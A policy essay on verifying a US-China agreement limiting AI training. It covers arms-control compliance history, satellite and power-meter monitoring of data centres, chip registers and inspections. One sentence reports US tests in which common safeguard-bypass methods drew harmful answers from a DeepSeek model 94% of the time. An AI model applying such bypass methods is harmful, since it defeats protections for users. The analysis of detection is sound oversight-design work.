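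Some of the counting rules were arbitrary. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry 16 to 20. It did so because both countries normally kept bomber weapons in storage, so inspectors would have found the aircraft empty. The negotiators had no natural unit for bomber weapons, just as R Street finds none for AI, so they agreed on one that was inaccurate but that both sides could check.

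The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which credits a series of treaties with helping. The end of the Cold War must also explain a good part of the fall, since the US and Russia had less use for the weapons.

New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sharing data. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes the State Department's conclusion that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it by a small number. A later American intelligence assessment, reported by the Arms Control Association, found that Russia had not exceeded the main limits. By either assessment, Russia was still roughly complying with the treaty's limits after four years without inspections.

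Russia had little to gain from slightly exceeding the limit. The United States had hundreds of spare weapons at its bomber bases and could have cancelled out any advantage by loading them within days or weeks. A country complying with an AI agreement could also tolerate some uncertainty about what the other was doing if it could catch up that fast.

### China's promises on weapons

McGuire calls China's record on arms control poor. The most systematic evidence about that record is in the State Department's compliance reports, but these give only one party's judgement, and the 2025 edition finds that the United States met all its own obligations in 2024. In *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, the Federation of American Scientists complained that an earlier edition offered little evidence for its charges. The coverage also changes between editions, and a comparison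 by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation shows that the section on biological weapons discussed only Russia in 2018 and added other countries in 2019.

The State Department uses the word "violation" only when it has concluded that one occurred. If the facts or the law remain uncertain, it reports a "concern". The main 2025 report covers China under two headings, biological weapons and nuclear testing, and lists concerns under both.

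The State Department believes China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, so if those dates are right, the programme continued for several years after China had promised to end it. China has submitted the convention's information forms every year since 1989 without mentioning the programme. American officials say they cannot tell whether China destroyed everything, and they worry about its military research on marine toxins, which could have peaceful or hostile uses. This evidence raises real doubts about Chinese openness, but it is weaker than the evidence against Russia, whose president admitted the Soviet programme.

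The Chemical Weapons Convention has much stronger checks. Member states declare their stocks and factories, and international inspectors visit them, including commercial plants. In 2022, the State Department named Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria, but not China, as having failed to keep their commitments (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*). In November 2024, however, American officials told a conference of the convention's members that they were concerned about China's interest in toxins and in drugs that could serve as weapons. Inspectors are much better at confirming what a country has declared than at finding what it has left out. They certified in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. A year later, according to the British government, Russian agents attacked a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent.

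China's promises on missile exports include no checks. China does not belong to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary group of 35 countries that restrict such exports, but in November 2000 it promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. In 2021 the United States sanctioned three entities in China for supplying Iran, North Korea and Syria with goods and technology that could help with such missiles, as Rosa Hernández and Quinn report. The Chinese government may have failed to control its exporters rather than approved the sales. That kind of failure would also be a problem under an AI agreement, because Chinese companies would train the models.

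The most serious recent accusation concerns nuclear testing, on which China says it observes a moratorium. In February 2026, a senior American official, Thomas DiNanno, said that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had muffled the explosion, apparently by setting it off in a large cavern. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reports that the organisation that monitors for nuclear tests detected nothing resembling one that day. But its network can reliably detect only explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and DiNanno spoke of planned tests in the hundreds of tons.

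Another official later said that a monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor at China's Lop Nur test site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The American government considered it a probable explosion. China called the charge a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. The timing gives some reason for caution, because DiNanno spoke the day after New START expired and a few months after Trump had called for new American tests. The State Department's April 2025 report had mentioned only general concerns about Chinese testing.

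More transparency might have settled the dispute. American officials say China refused to allow seismic stations as close to its Lop Nur test site as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada. The treaty banning all nuclear tests has procedures for investigating suspicious events, but they can't be used until it enters into force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

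### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

The best measured of China's promises to the United States is about hacking. In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through computer networks to help its companies compete. The agreement still allowed spying for national security. It included no inspections, but security companies that investigate break-ins could count the ones they saw.

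The security firm FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) counts 262 break-ins by these groups, 182 of them at American organisations. The number of break-ins active in a month fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016, according to *A New Old Threat*, a paper by Segal and Laskai for the Council on Foreign Relations. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its word.

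However, the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. FireEye attributes it to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hackers and American pressure. The US Justice Department had charged five Chinese officers in May 2014, and the Obama administration was preparing sanctions in the summer of 2015. The understanding may still have reinforced the decline.

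Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. At one American technology company, hackers collected data about navigation software and seemed to be preparing to extract it. FireEye could not always tell whether such break-ins violated the understanding, because navigation technology is useful to armies as well as companies.

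In 2018, American experts still could not agree whether China was complying with the 2015 espionage agreement. The US Trade Representative said that commercial hacking had continued in violation of the deal, according to Asia Times. In April, CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, published the view that few intrusions since 2015 had obviously broken its terms. In July, the State Department was still "monitoring" China's compliance (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). The same month, James Lewis, a specialist at the think tank CSIS, said that most people thought the deal was holding (Mitchell 2018, *CSIS' Lewis*). A few months later, an Australian study concluded that China was clearly or probably breaking its promises to the United States, Australia and Germany, according to Segal.

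Segal and Laskai give two explanations for the hackers' return. China may never have meant to stop, and may have used the understanding as cover while it transferred the work from the army to more skilled hackers in the Ministry of State Security. The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h*, a summary of the Australian study, also describes this transfer. Alternatively, China may have complied while relations were good, then decided it had little left to gain once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment.

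Under the first explanation, much of the measured improvement was better concealment, so a similar drop in visible violations of an AI agreement would be poor evidence of compliance. Under the second, China would genuinely comply, but only for as long as the surrounding bargain lasted. The published figures cannot show which explanation is right. Vague terms made the dispute worse, and an AI agreement that banned "dangerous" training runs without setting a numerical threshold would risk the same problem.

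### Refusing limits instead of breaking them

China has avoided promising anything about the size of its nuclear arsenal. In 2024 it suspended talks with the United States on nuclear stability over American trade restrictions and arms sales to Taiwan. In February 2026 its ambassador for disarmament called three-way talks with the United States and Russia "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible", according to the Associated Press's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Two months later, China's director-general for disarmament said China had "no interest" in strategic stability talks, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*.

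Chinese officials argue that their arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. But it is growing quickly. The American government says it has increased from about 200 warheads to more than 600 and may match the American one within four or five years. To match even the 1,550 warheads that New START allowed the United States to deploy, China would have to add roughly 190 a year for five years.

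This refusal both supports and weakens the one-way argument. It suggests that China would be reluctant to accept limits on AI while it is behind, as McGuire predicts. But a government that planned to sign treaties and ignore them would have little reason to refuse so stubbornly. It could have accepted a cap on warheads, collected the diplomatic credit and carried on building in secret. China may have stayed out because it expected other countries to notice any cheating, or because it takes formal limits more seriously than the critics think.

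### How long violations stayed hidden

To be timely, detection of a secret training run would have to come within a few months, the length of the American lead. The table shows how long the American government took to report some earlier violations, including alleged ones.

| Violation or alleged violation | Began | Official American report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975, when the ban took force | 1984 | 9 years |
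| Russian missile banned by the INF Treaty | 2008, first tests | 2014 | 6 years |
| Chinese commercial hacking | After September 2015 | March 2018 | Up to 2½ years |
| Chinese nuclear test | June 2020 | February 2026 | Over 5½ years |
| Small Russian excess under New START | During 2024 | January 2025 | Up to about a year |

All but the last of these delays are several times longer than the American lead in AI. They probably overstate how long detection took, because governments often wait a long time to announce a violation they know about, either to protect their sources or to try diplomacy first. Even so, they give little reason to expect intelligence agencies alone to catch a hidden training run within a few months. The shortest upper limit on detection time is for New START, where the Americans already knew what to look for from years of inspections and shared data.

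### The American record of leaving

The United States has seldom faced a credible charge of secretly breaking a major arms control treaty, but it does leave such treaties. In 2002 it withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited defences against nuclear missiles since 1972. The Soviet Union had said that such a step would justify leaving START, a nuclear arms treaty, but Russia stayed in. In 2018 Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran, a more secretive country than the United States, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits.

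Other American exits followed actions by Russia. The United States left the INF Treaty after years of complaints about the banned missile. In December 2023 it suspended a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, a month after Russia withdrew from it. It also left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. When New START was about to expire, Russia offered to observe its limits for another year, though without verification. Trump at first said this sounded like a good idea, but he chose not to extend the treaty and called for a "new, improved, and modernized" one (quoted in Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026).

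American compliance has been imperfect in other respects. The Chemical Weapons Convention required members to destroy their stockpiles by 2012 at the latest, and the United States finished in July 2023. It did so openly, with inspectors watching, and no one has identified a military advantage from the delay. This is very different from hiding a weapons programme, but a Chinese official could fairly say that the United States missed a binding deadline by 11 years.

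Leaving an agreement openly is usually legal, and it is much less dangerous than cheating because the other side knows it is free to respond. New START, for example, allowed either country to withdraw with three months' notice. But leaving can hurt a partner that has already made concessions it cannot take back. If China declared its chips and data centres under an AI agreement and the next American president withdrew, China could resume any training it had stopped, but the United States would keep the list. The critics' premise that an open state keeps its agreements is about half right, because American law and the press make secret violations difficult but elections make long-term promises less certain.

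### What the old treaties cannot settle

Both sides choose examples that support their case. R Street uses two failed treaties to illustrate the dangers of agreements. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) compares AI with the nuclear arms race of the late 1950s and early 1960s and argues for a new détente based on AI arms control. Reading only one of these papers would give a misleading impression of how often such agreements work.

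Even a fair selection of past agreements would be too small to give a useful estimate. Suppose someone found four that closely resembled a proposed AI treaty, and China had broken three of them. If each counts as an independent trial, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate of cheating runs from about 19% to 99%. In the invented example of the training-run limit, the deal would need no monitoring at the low end of that range, while no amount of monitoring would be enough at the high end.

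The better record of treaties with inspections is also hard to interpret. Governments tend to accept inspectors when they already intend to comply, as Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev probably did in 1987, so the inspections may deserve only part of the credit. And the record leaves out violations that nobody discovered, which can make treaties look more successful than they were.

It is also impossible to observe how an arms race would have gone without a treaty. Without the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union might have built the same weapons, and the United States would probably still have given up its own. Without the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States might have completed the battleships it had already begun and left Japan further behind, or Congress might have refused to pay for them.

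## Finding out what each side can see without the other's help

Critics of an agreement assume that Americans cannot see into China while everyone can see into America. Anyone can already check part of this, because researchers and journalists monitor AI in both countries without either government's help and publish what they find. They use commercial satellite images, public records and leaks. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but they do not publish their error rates.

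### Measuring a Chinese data centre from above

Cottier and Bye compared the largest American data centre with Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists the evidence on the campus building by building. In August 2026 the campus had about 170 megawatts (MW) of power for its computers and as much computing capacity as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which analysts use as a common unit.

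Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the heat has to leave the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to work back from the cooling equipment. An analyst identifies the type of cooler in a satellite picture, counts the units and measures their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, then gives the capacity of each unit:

power for computers = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

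number of chips = power for computers ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead)

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Pictures don't show the type of chip, so Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying or making about three months before a building opened. The Spanish technology site Xataka reports in *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* that this method gives roughly 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones for Horinger. A 910C has about 76% of an H100's capacity.

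The pictures also show when each building began operating. A satellite records different colours a moment apart, so a spinning fan leaves a coloured smear.

| Date | Evidence | Campus total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 complete, fans turning | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 complete, fans turning, cars parked in front | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 complete, fans turning | 81,000 |
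| December 2026 (forecast) | Local government notice that Building 2 is finished, plus three months to install servers | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (forecast) | Building 6 under construction in August 2026 | 141,000 |

Epoch AI's forecast for Building 2 relies on a Chinese government notice, although Xataka writes that Epoch AI used no official data. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei's buildings are about 76% full, the reported average for the whole Horinger development area. The August figure of 81,000 would be about 107,000 if the buildings were full and about 53,000 if they were half full.

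The cooling model adds its own error. In theory, a cooler's real capacity could be double or half the estimate, but Epoch AI calculates that 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Horinger means about 120 to 240 MW. That may be a little optimistic, because Epoch AI checked the model partly on cases it had also used to tune it. But other equipment at Horinger supports the estimate. Xataka gives 286 MW for four buildings, including the one due to open in December, compared with 304 MW for the electrical substation and 230 MW for the backup generators.

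An error of a factor of 1.4 would put Horinger at between 5% and 10% of the largest American site instead of 7%. That range is still precise enough to show which country has the bigger data centre. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, which was impossible for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

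American companies' statements need checking too. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that satellite pictures showed only 350 MW of cooling at Colossus 2 in Tennessee, although Elon Musk's company had claimed a gigawatt. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also found discrepancies between announcements and pictures at the older Colossus site in Memphis and a data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

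### Why a visible building does not reveal what its chips compute

Even a good picture of a site can leave out who owns and uses its chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that this Chinese campus, which is larger than Horinger and also in Inner Mongolia, has the capacity of 123,000 H100s. It lists ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, as both owner and user of the chips, but marks both entries as speculative. Epoch AI can usually name the owner and user of record-sized American sites, such as Colossus 1, which SpaceX owns and Anthropic uses. But American companies also keep many rental deals secret. To estimate how many chips OpenAI has, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* starts from the megawatts the company added and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time.

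Knowing the user would still not show whether the chips are training a model or serving customers, but the two use power differently. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so their power use drops about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter to detect this pattern. It caught at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not disguise, with false alarms in 1% of other cases. But the meter has to be at the data centre and take at least two readings a second, so a satellite that photographs the roof every few weeks cannot replace it.

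A large campus can also finish a run between images. In an earlier example, 10,000 chips took 90 days to complete a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. All of Horinger could complete it in less than six days if its chips also achieved 40% of their top speed. Epoch AI's record of the site includes seven high-resolution images from almost three years, and even daily images would show only the same fans running.

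Spare capacity makes the problem worse. The Chinese technology company Tencent estimated that AI chips in Chinese computing centres are in use less than 30% of the time on average, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026). If so, counting buildings overstates how much China computes, but a company could also use idle chips for a secret run without building anything new.

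For now, outsiders learn what a data centre is used for mainly from human sources. TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with the plan, that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to serve users rather than train models. If DeepSeek later decided to use the chips for training, the building would probably look the same.

### Small and hidden sites

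*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be for outsiders to miss it. At about 10 MW, enough for 10,000 H100s, it needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on so small a building. At 1 MW it can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and at 100 kW it fits in a 12-metre container. The paper cites an automatic classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may see more.

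Those results apply to buildings that nobody tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the larger one difficult to hide. The smaller one could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% of its top speed, twice as much as the run in the earlier example.

Power consumption is the hardest thing to conceal. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. An analyst could look for that load on the grid, but a government could bypass the grid with a reactor like those on aircraft carriers. China's grid is harder to search from outside because even ordinary data-centre consumption there is difficult to estimate for lack of data, according to Columbia Business School. In the United States,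 data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and local governments often post the permit documents online.

New designs could make data-centre roofs less informative in both countries. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external fans but can hold tens of thousands of the company's own chips. The Chinese company Envision does without conventional central chillers at a campus in Inner Mongolia designed for 800 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. The article also gives an example of Chinese openness. Researchers from the American firm SemiAnalysis visited the campus in September 2026 and described the power system inside one hall, although the two internet companies that will use the site remain unnamed.

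Public data are incomplete even for America. Epoch AI estimates that its database of mostly American sites covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in smaller or less publicised buildings, not secret ones.

### Chip supply

Some of the best evidence about China's chips comes from American companies' accounts. Nvidia reported that it sold no H20 chips in China in the quarter ending in July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Smuggled chips are harder to count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a scheme for checking customers' identities, or something similar, to enforce its existing rules and learn how buyers get round them.

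Estimates of China's total compute are very uncertain. A second ChinaTalk article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimates the total from how much AI people in China use. It assumes that between 10% and 30% of the country's chips are working at any moment, and each percentage point moves the total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents. For the same amount of work, the 10% figure implies three times as many chips as the 30% figure.

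Chinese officials also publish totals, but these are hard to interpret. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an official national figure of 788 exaflops (1 exaflop is 10^18 operations a second) for June 2025. That figure assumes 16-bit numbers, and chips can work about twice as fast with the 8-bit numbers Epoch AI uses. ABC Color gives an official figure of 146 exaflops of AI capacity for the Horinger development area but doesn't state the number format. This would equal about 148,000 H100s if the figure assumes 16-bit numbers, but only 74,000 if it assumes 8-bit numbers. The larger number is more plausible because the smaller one is below Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's campus alone, but a treaty would have to specify the format.

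### Military use

In 2021, private analysts used commercial satellite pictures to expose secret Chinese military construction, which appeared to be at least three large fields of missile silos. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* noted that the Chinese government had neither confirmed nor denied this. Good Authority, a political science site, points out that private organisations, not the American or Chinese government, decided when the public would learn of the fields.

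Such analysts can find less evidence of military AI, because a model that recommends targets can run in an ordinary data centre. Strider's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), written with an American group that promotes US technological competitiveness, counts more than 250 AI data centres in China and traces links to the armed forces. Strider sells this kind of intelligence, so it has an interest in finding connections. These links also show only that the armed forces might have access to a data centre, not which decisions they leave to AI.

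A Chinese analyst of the US military can read congressional hearings, budget documents, contracts and critical press coverage. These sources reveal a lot about what the armed forces buy, but classified operations stay hidden.

### What companies tell the public

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of information they might disclose, from the sources of their training data to how people use their products. It was the first edition to include Chinese companies.

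The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Among American companies, IBM scored 95, while Musk's xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the American company Meta averaged 30, although all three publish weights. The published averages imply that the other four companies in the middle group, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, averaged about 40. American companies did slightly better overall than foreign ones, mostly because they disclosed more about topics like usage policies. Training compute, which matters more for a limit on development, was among the topics companies were most secretive about.

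The index scores developers on what they disclose publicly, including things no treaty would cover, such as the pay of people who label data. It does not measure what a determined foreign government could find out. But the differences between American companies were far larger than the average difference between American and foreign ones, so nationality is a poor guide to how much a developer publishes.

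Chinese companies are more open about the models themselves, because they publish weights that outsiders can test. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, describes US government tests in which common methods of getting round safeguards produced harmful answers from a DeepSeek model 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American models. Chinese researchers can test American models only through whatever access the companies allow, and OpenAI and Anthropic shut out users in China. Even so, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab evaluated 18 models for serious risks in July 2025.

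China's compulsory registration of models gives information to Chinese regulators, and as Sheehan explains, the early rules were mainly about controlling what AI spreads online. A foreign government can infer only that a registered model exists and has gone through some tests, and would need the regulators' help to see more.

### Why published weights do not reveal the next training run

Weights are the result of a run that has already ended. They show how many parameters a model has, and a common rule of thumb turns this into an estimate of the compute used:

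training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters active at each step × number of word fragments in the training data

The published file contains the parameters but not the amount of training data, which has to come from the developer's technical paper. A model with 50 billion active parameters and 20 trillion fragments of text would need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, but if the developer actually used twice as much text, the true figure would be twice as high. The formula also leaves out failed runs, experiments and much of the later training that teaches a model to solve problems.

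A model's weights also don't prove which chips trained it. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* considers whether this is technically plausible, since the model alone can't show whether the claim is true. By the time a company publishes a model, it may already be using its chips to train a much larger one that it will never release.

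The leak in that article's title was a transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which became public in August 2026. He described in detail Huawei's machines, his company's computing resources and how it trains models. Chinese companies can evidently lose control of their secrets too. But one leak about a company's general work is weak evidence that someone would risk prison to report a secret training run ordered by the state.

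### Models and accidents inside companies

American secrecy matters most for unreleased models. American companies probably have the strongest ones, and none of the estimates of the American lead includes them, so a Chinese official would have to guess how far ahead OpenAI or Anthropic is. Chinese companies may also be hiding strong models, so American officials have the same problem, though probably with less capable models.

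Sales, customers and public test results normally give outsiders some idea of what a model can do. A model that a company uses only for its own research has none of these. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) notes that a violator could delay a model's wider effects by keeping it inside one organisation, for example to do AI research. A speed limit on AI-led research would cover this kind of use, so a Chinese government that agreed to one would have good reason to doubt American compliance.

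China could learn something about American AI development from public sources. Employees sign public letters and resign in protest, lawsuits can bring internal documents into court, and listed companies have to publish accounts. Developers also issue safety reports, though they choose what goes in them.

OpenAI published a long account of the attack on Hugging Face and let outsiders investigate, but only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, about seven weeks after OpenAI's staff noticed the first signs. An unaided observer would have learned a great deal about the accident, but too late to distinguish it from a deliberate attack while it was happening.

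Silence from a Chinese company is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that there was no accident or that the company or government suppressed the news. Even the Chinese government may not know about an accident. In 2018, the scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had secretly edited the genes of newborn twins. According to the Foreign Affairs article, Chinese authorities first praised the work, then punished him after an international outcry.

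### Which side is harder to read

China is less transparent than the US overall, but not in every respect. Satellites show large data centres in both countries about equally well, and Chinese models are easier to examine than American ones. The US is at the greatest disadvantage where detection depends on people being free to talk, as with a secret training run in a known building. The critics are therefore right about the kind of cheating that worries them most, but they understate how much outsiders can see of Chinese AI.

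| Item | What outsiders can learn about China | What outsiders can learn about the United States | Harder to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Power usually within a factor of 1.4; user often unknown | Similar accuracy, with permits and more often a named user | China, slightly |
| Small or hidden sites | Little below 10 MW | Little from above, but more from permits and staff | China |
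| What the chips compute | Occasional leaks | Leaks, staff and company statements | China, though neither is easy |
| Chip supply | Some legal imports, from American company accounts; total perhaps only within a factor of three | Company accounts and announcements, with some inference | China |
| Military use | Construction and some links to companies | Budgets, contracts and press reports, but not classified uses | China |
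| Company research | Technical papers and occasional leaks | Safety reports, press and staff; training methods mostly secret | About equal |
| Released models | Full examination of those with published weights | Tests through access the company controls | United States |
| Unreleased models | Very little | Very little until the company or its staff speak | Both; the United States probably has more to hide |
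| Accidents | Little, and silence is ambiguous | Detailed accounts, sometimes weeks late | China |

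## Designing checks on large training runs

A satellite can show that a data centre exists but not whether its chips are training a model, so an agreement on training runs needs checks that both governments help to carry out. Each might promise to tell the other before anyone on its territory starts a run above 10^26 FLOP. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at RAND, splits the checking of such promises into two jobs. Inspectors have to confirm that declared runs match their declarations and rule out undeclared runs in both known and hidden data centres.

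A government that wanted to cheat would pick the route that was easiest to hide, so, according to the paper, the system is only about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part. The weakest part is usually the search for hidden chips, and its difficulty depends on how many chips a secret run would need.

### How many chips a secret run needs

Take a chip that can do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers, and assume that it achieves 40% of this in practice. In 100 days it performs

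10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 29,000 of these chips, which draw roughly 40 megawatts (MW). A run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 290 chips and 0.4 MW. Newer chips, and the 8-bit numbers that developers increasingly use, reduce both figures:

| Chip | Operations per second | Run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | Run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
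| Huawei Ascend 910C, 16-bit | 0.76 × 10^15 | 38,000 chips, 57 MW | 380 chips, 0.6 MW |
| Nvidia H100, 16-bit | 10^15 | 29,000 chips, 40 MW | 290 chips, 0.4 MW |
| Nvidia H100, 8-bit | 2 × 10^15 | 14,500 chips, 20 MW | 145 chips, 0.2 MW |
| Nvidia Blackwell, 8-bit | 5 × 10^15 | 5,800 chips, 12 MW | 58 chips, 0.1 MW |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, roughly estimates how hard such sites would be to find in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It considers 100,000 H100s hard to hide and thinks intelligence agencies can probably find 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000, and expects fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A determined search could therefore find the larger run, though only just if the run used Blackwell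 chips. The smaller run would be quite difficult to find because it fits in a single modern server rack.

For this reason, high limits on training compute are easier to enforce than low ones. A cheat could use half as many chips by training for 200 days instead of 100, but inspectors would then have twice as long to find them.

A high threshold also leaves more AI development outside the rules. MIRI's draft puts the training of DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so its developer could have used about 25 times as much compute without exceeding 10^26. American companies have far more compute and would probably have more runs to declare. A threshold that is easy to verify could therefore apply mainly to the United States, even if China never cheated.

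### From the factory to the data centre

An agreement on declared runs could use several kinds of check, which are at very different stages of development:

| Check | What it can establish | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | How many chips exist and where they are | Sales records exist; an international register is only proposed |
| Declarations and site visits | That known sites hold the chips on the list | Ready; inspectors do similar work at nuclear plants |
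| Power meters and network taps | How much the chips compute, and what kind of work they do | Prototypes |
| Recomputing samples | That the recorded work really took place | Prototypes |
| Security features in chips | What each chip ran | Commercial versions exist; versions that could withstand a hostile government are only proposed |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever staff know, including about hidden sites | Ready, but nobody knows how well they would work |

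A chip register is practical because so few companies make advanced chips. According to MIRI's draft, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced AI processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to make them, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through packaging and assembly to its data centre. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, so nobody could write chips off and use them elsewhere.

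Inspectors add up the chips a country has made and imported, subtract those it has exported or destroyed, and compare the result with what they find at declared sites. If the expected total is a million H100-equivalents, a secret run of 10^26 FLOP would use 2.9% of them, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would use 0.03%. A 5% error in the count could hide one of the larger runs or about 170 of the smaller ones.

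For now, the error for China is much bigger than 5%, since outside estimates of its total compute differ by a factor of three. A register would track new chips well, but it would not find those companies already have. MIRI's draft therefore requires locating the existing stock, because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share. The problem would shrink with time, since AI chips are typically useful for only a few years.

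Smuggled chips are especially hard to count because the manufacturer's records list a buyer in another country, so the chips appear to be missing from there and not from China. They would also be ideal for a secret project, because no official record places them in China. The Chinese government might not know about all of them either, if private companies bought them through middlemen.

A treaty could offer to accept any chip that its owner declared within a few months, even if it had been smuggled. This would make the register more complete, but it would pardon the smugglers and weaken American export controls. Without such an offer, China would have a reason to leave smuggled chips off its list even if it had no plan to train anything forbidden, and inspectors who found them could not easily tell whether China had been hiding the smuggling or a forbidden training run.

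Chinese-made chips would be harder to track than Nvidia's. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests making the leading chip producers hand over detailed records of what they make and sell. The US government could demand this of Nvidia, but the Chinese government could pressure Huawei and its suppliers over what they report. Inspectors would need to do their own count of the chips leaving Chinese factories.

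### Declarations and site visits

Under MIRI's draft, each country would have 120 days to list its chip clusters, with their locations, chip types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. It would update the list at least every 90 days. For the simpler agreement on declared runs, each government would also report where and when a large run would start and how many FLOP it would use.

An inspector who finds 40,000 chips in a hall that officially holds 20,000 has found a violation without having to work out what they were doing. Inspectors would not need to look at every chip. If 1% of the chips on a site's list had gone elsewhere, checking 300 serial numbers at random would reveal at least one missing chip 95% of the time.

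The International Atomic Energy Agency already works on this scale. According to MIRI's draft, it monitors nuclear sites around the world with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. A camera over a row of servers could similarly show whether anyone had added or removed equipment between inspections.

Routine visits don't cover sites that are missing from the list, so the draft includes challenge inspections modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would decide by consensus whether to approve them. Negotiators would have to make sure that neither country could use the consensus rule to block an inspection on its own territory.

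### Finding out what the chips are doing

A power meter is the simplest instrument for checking large training runs. Inspectors can use its readings to recognise undisguised training, as in the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues. The readings can also help them estimate how much work the chips did in total, which they can compare with the work the operator declared.

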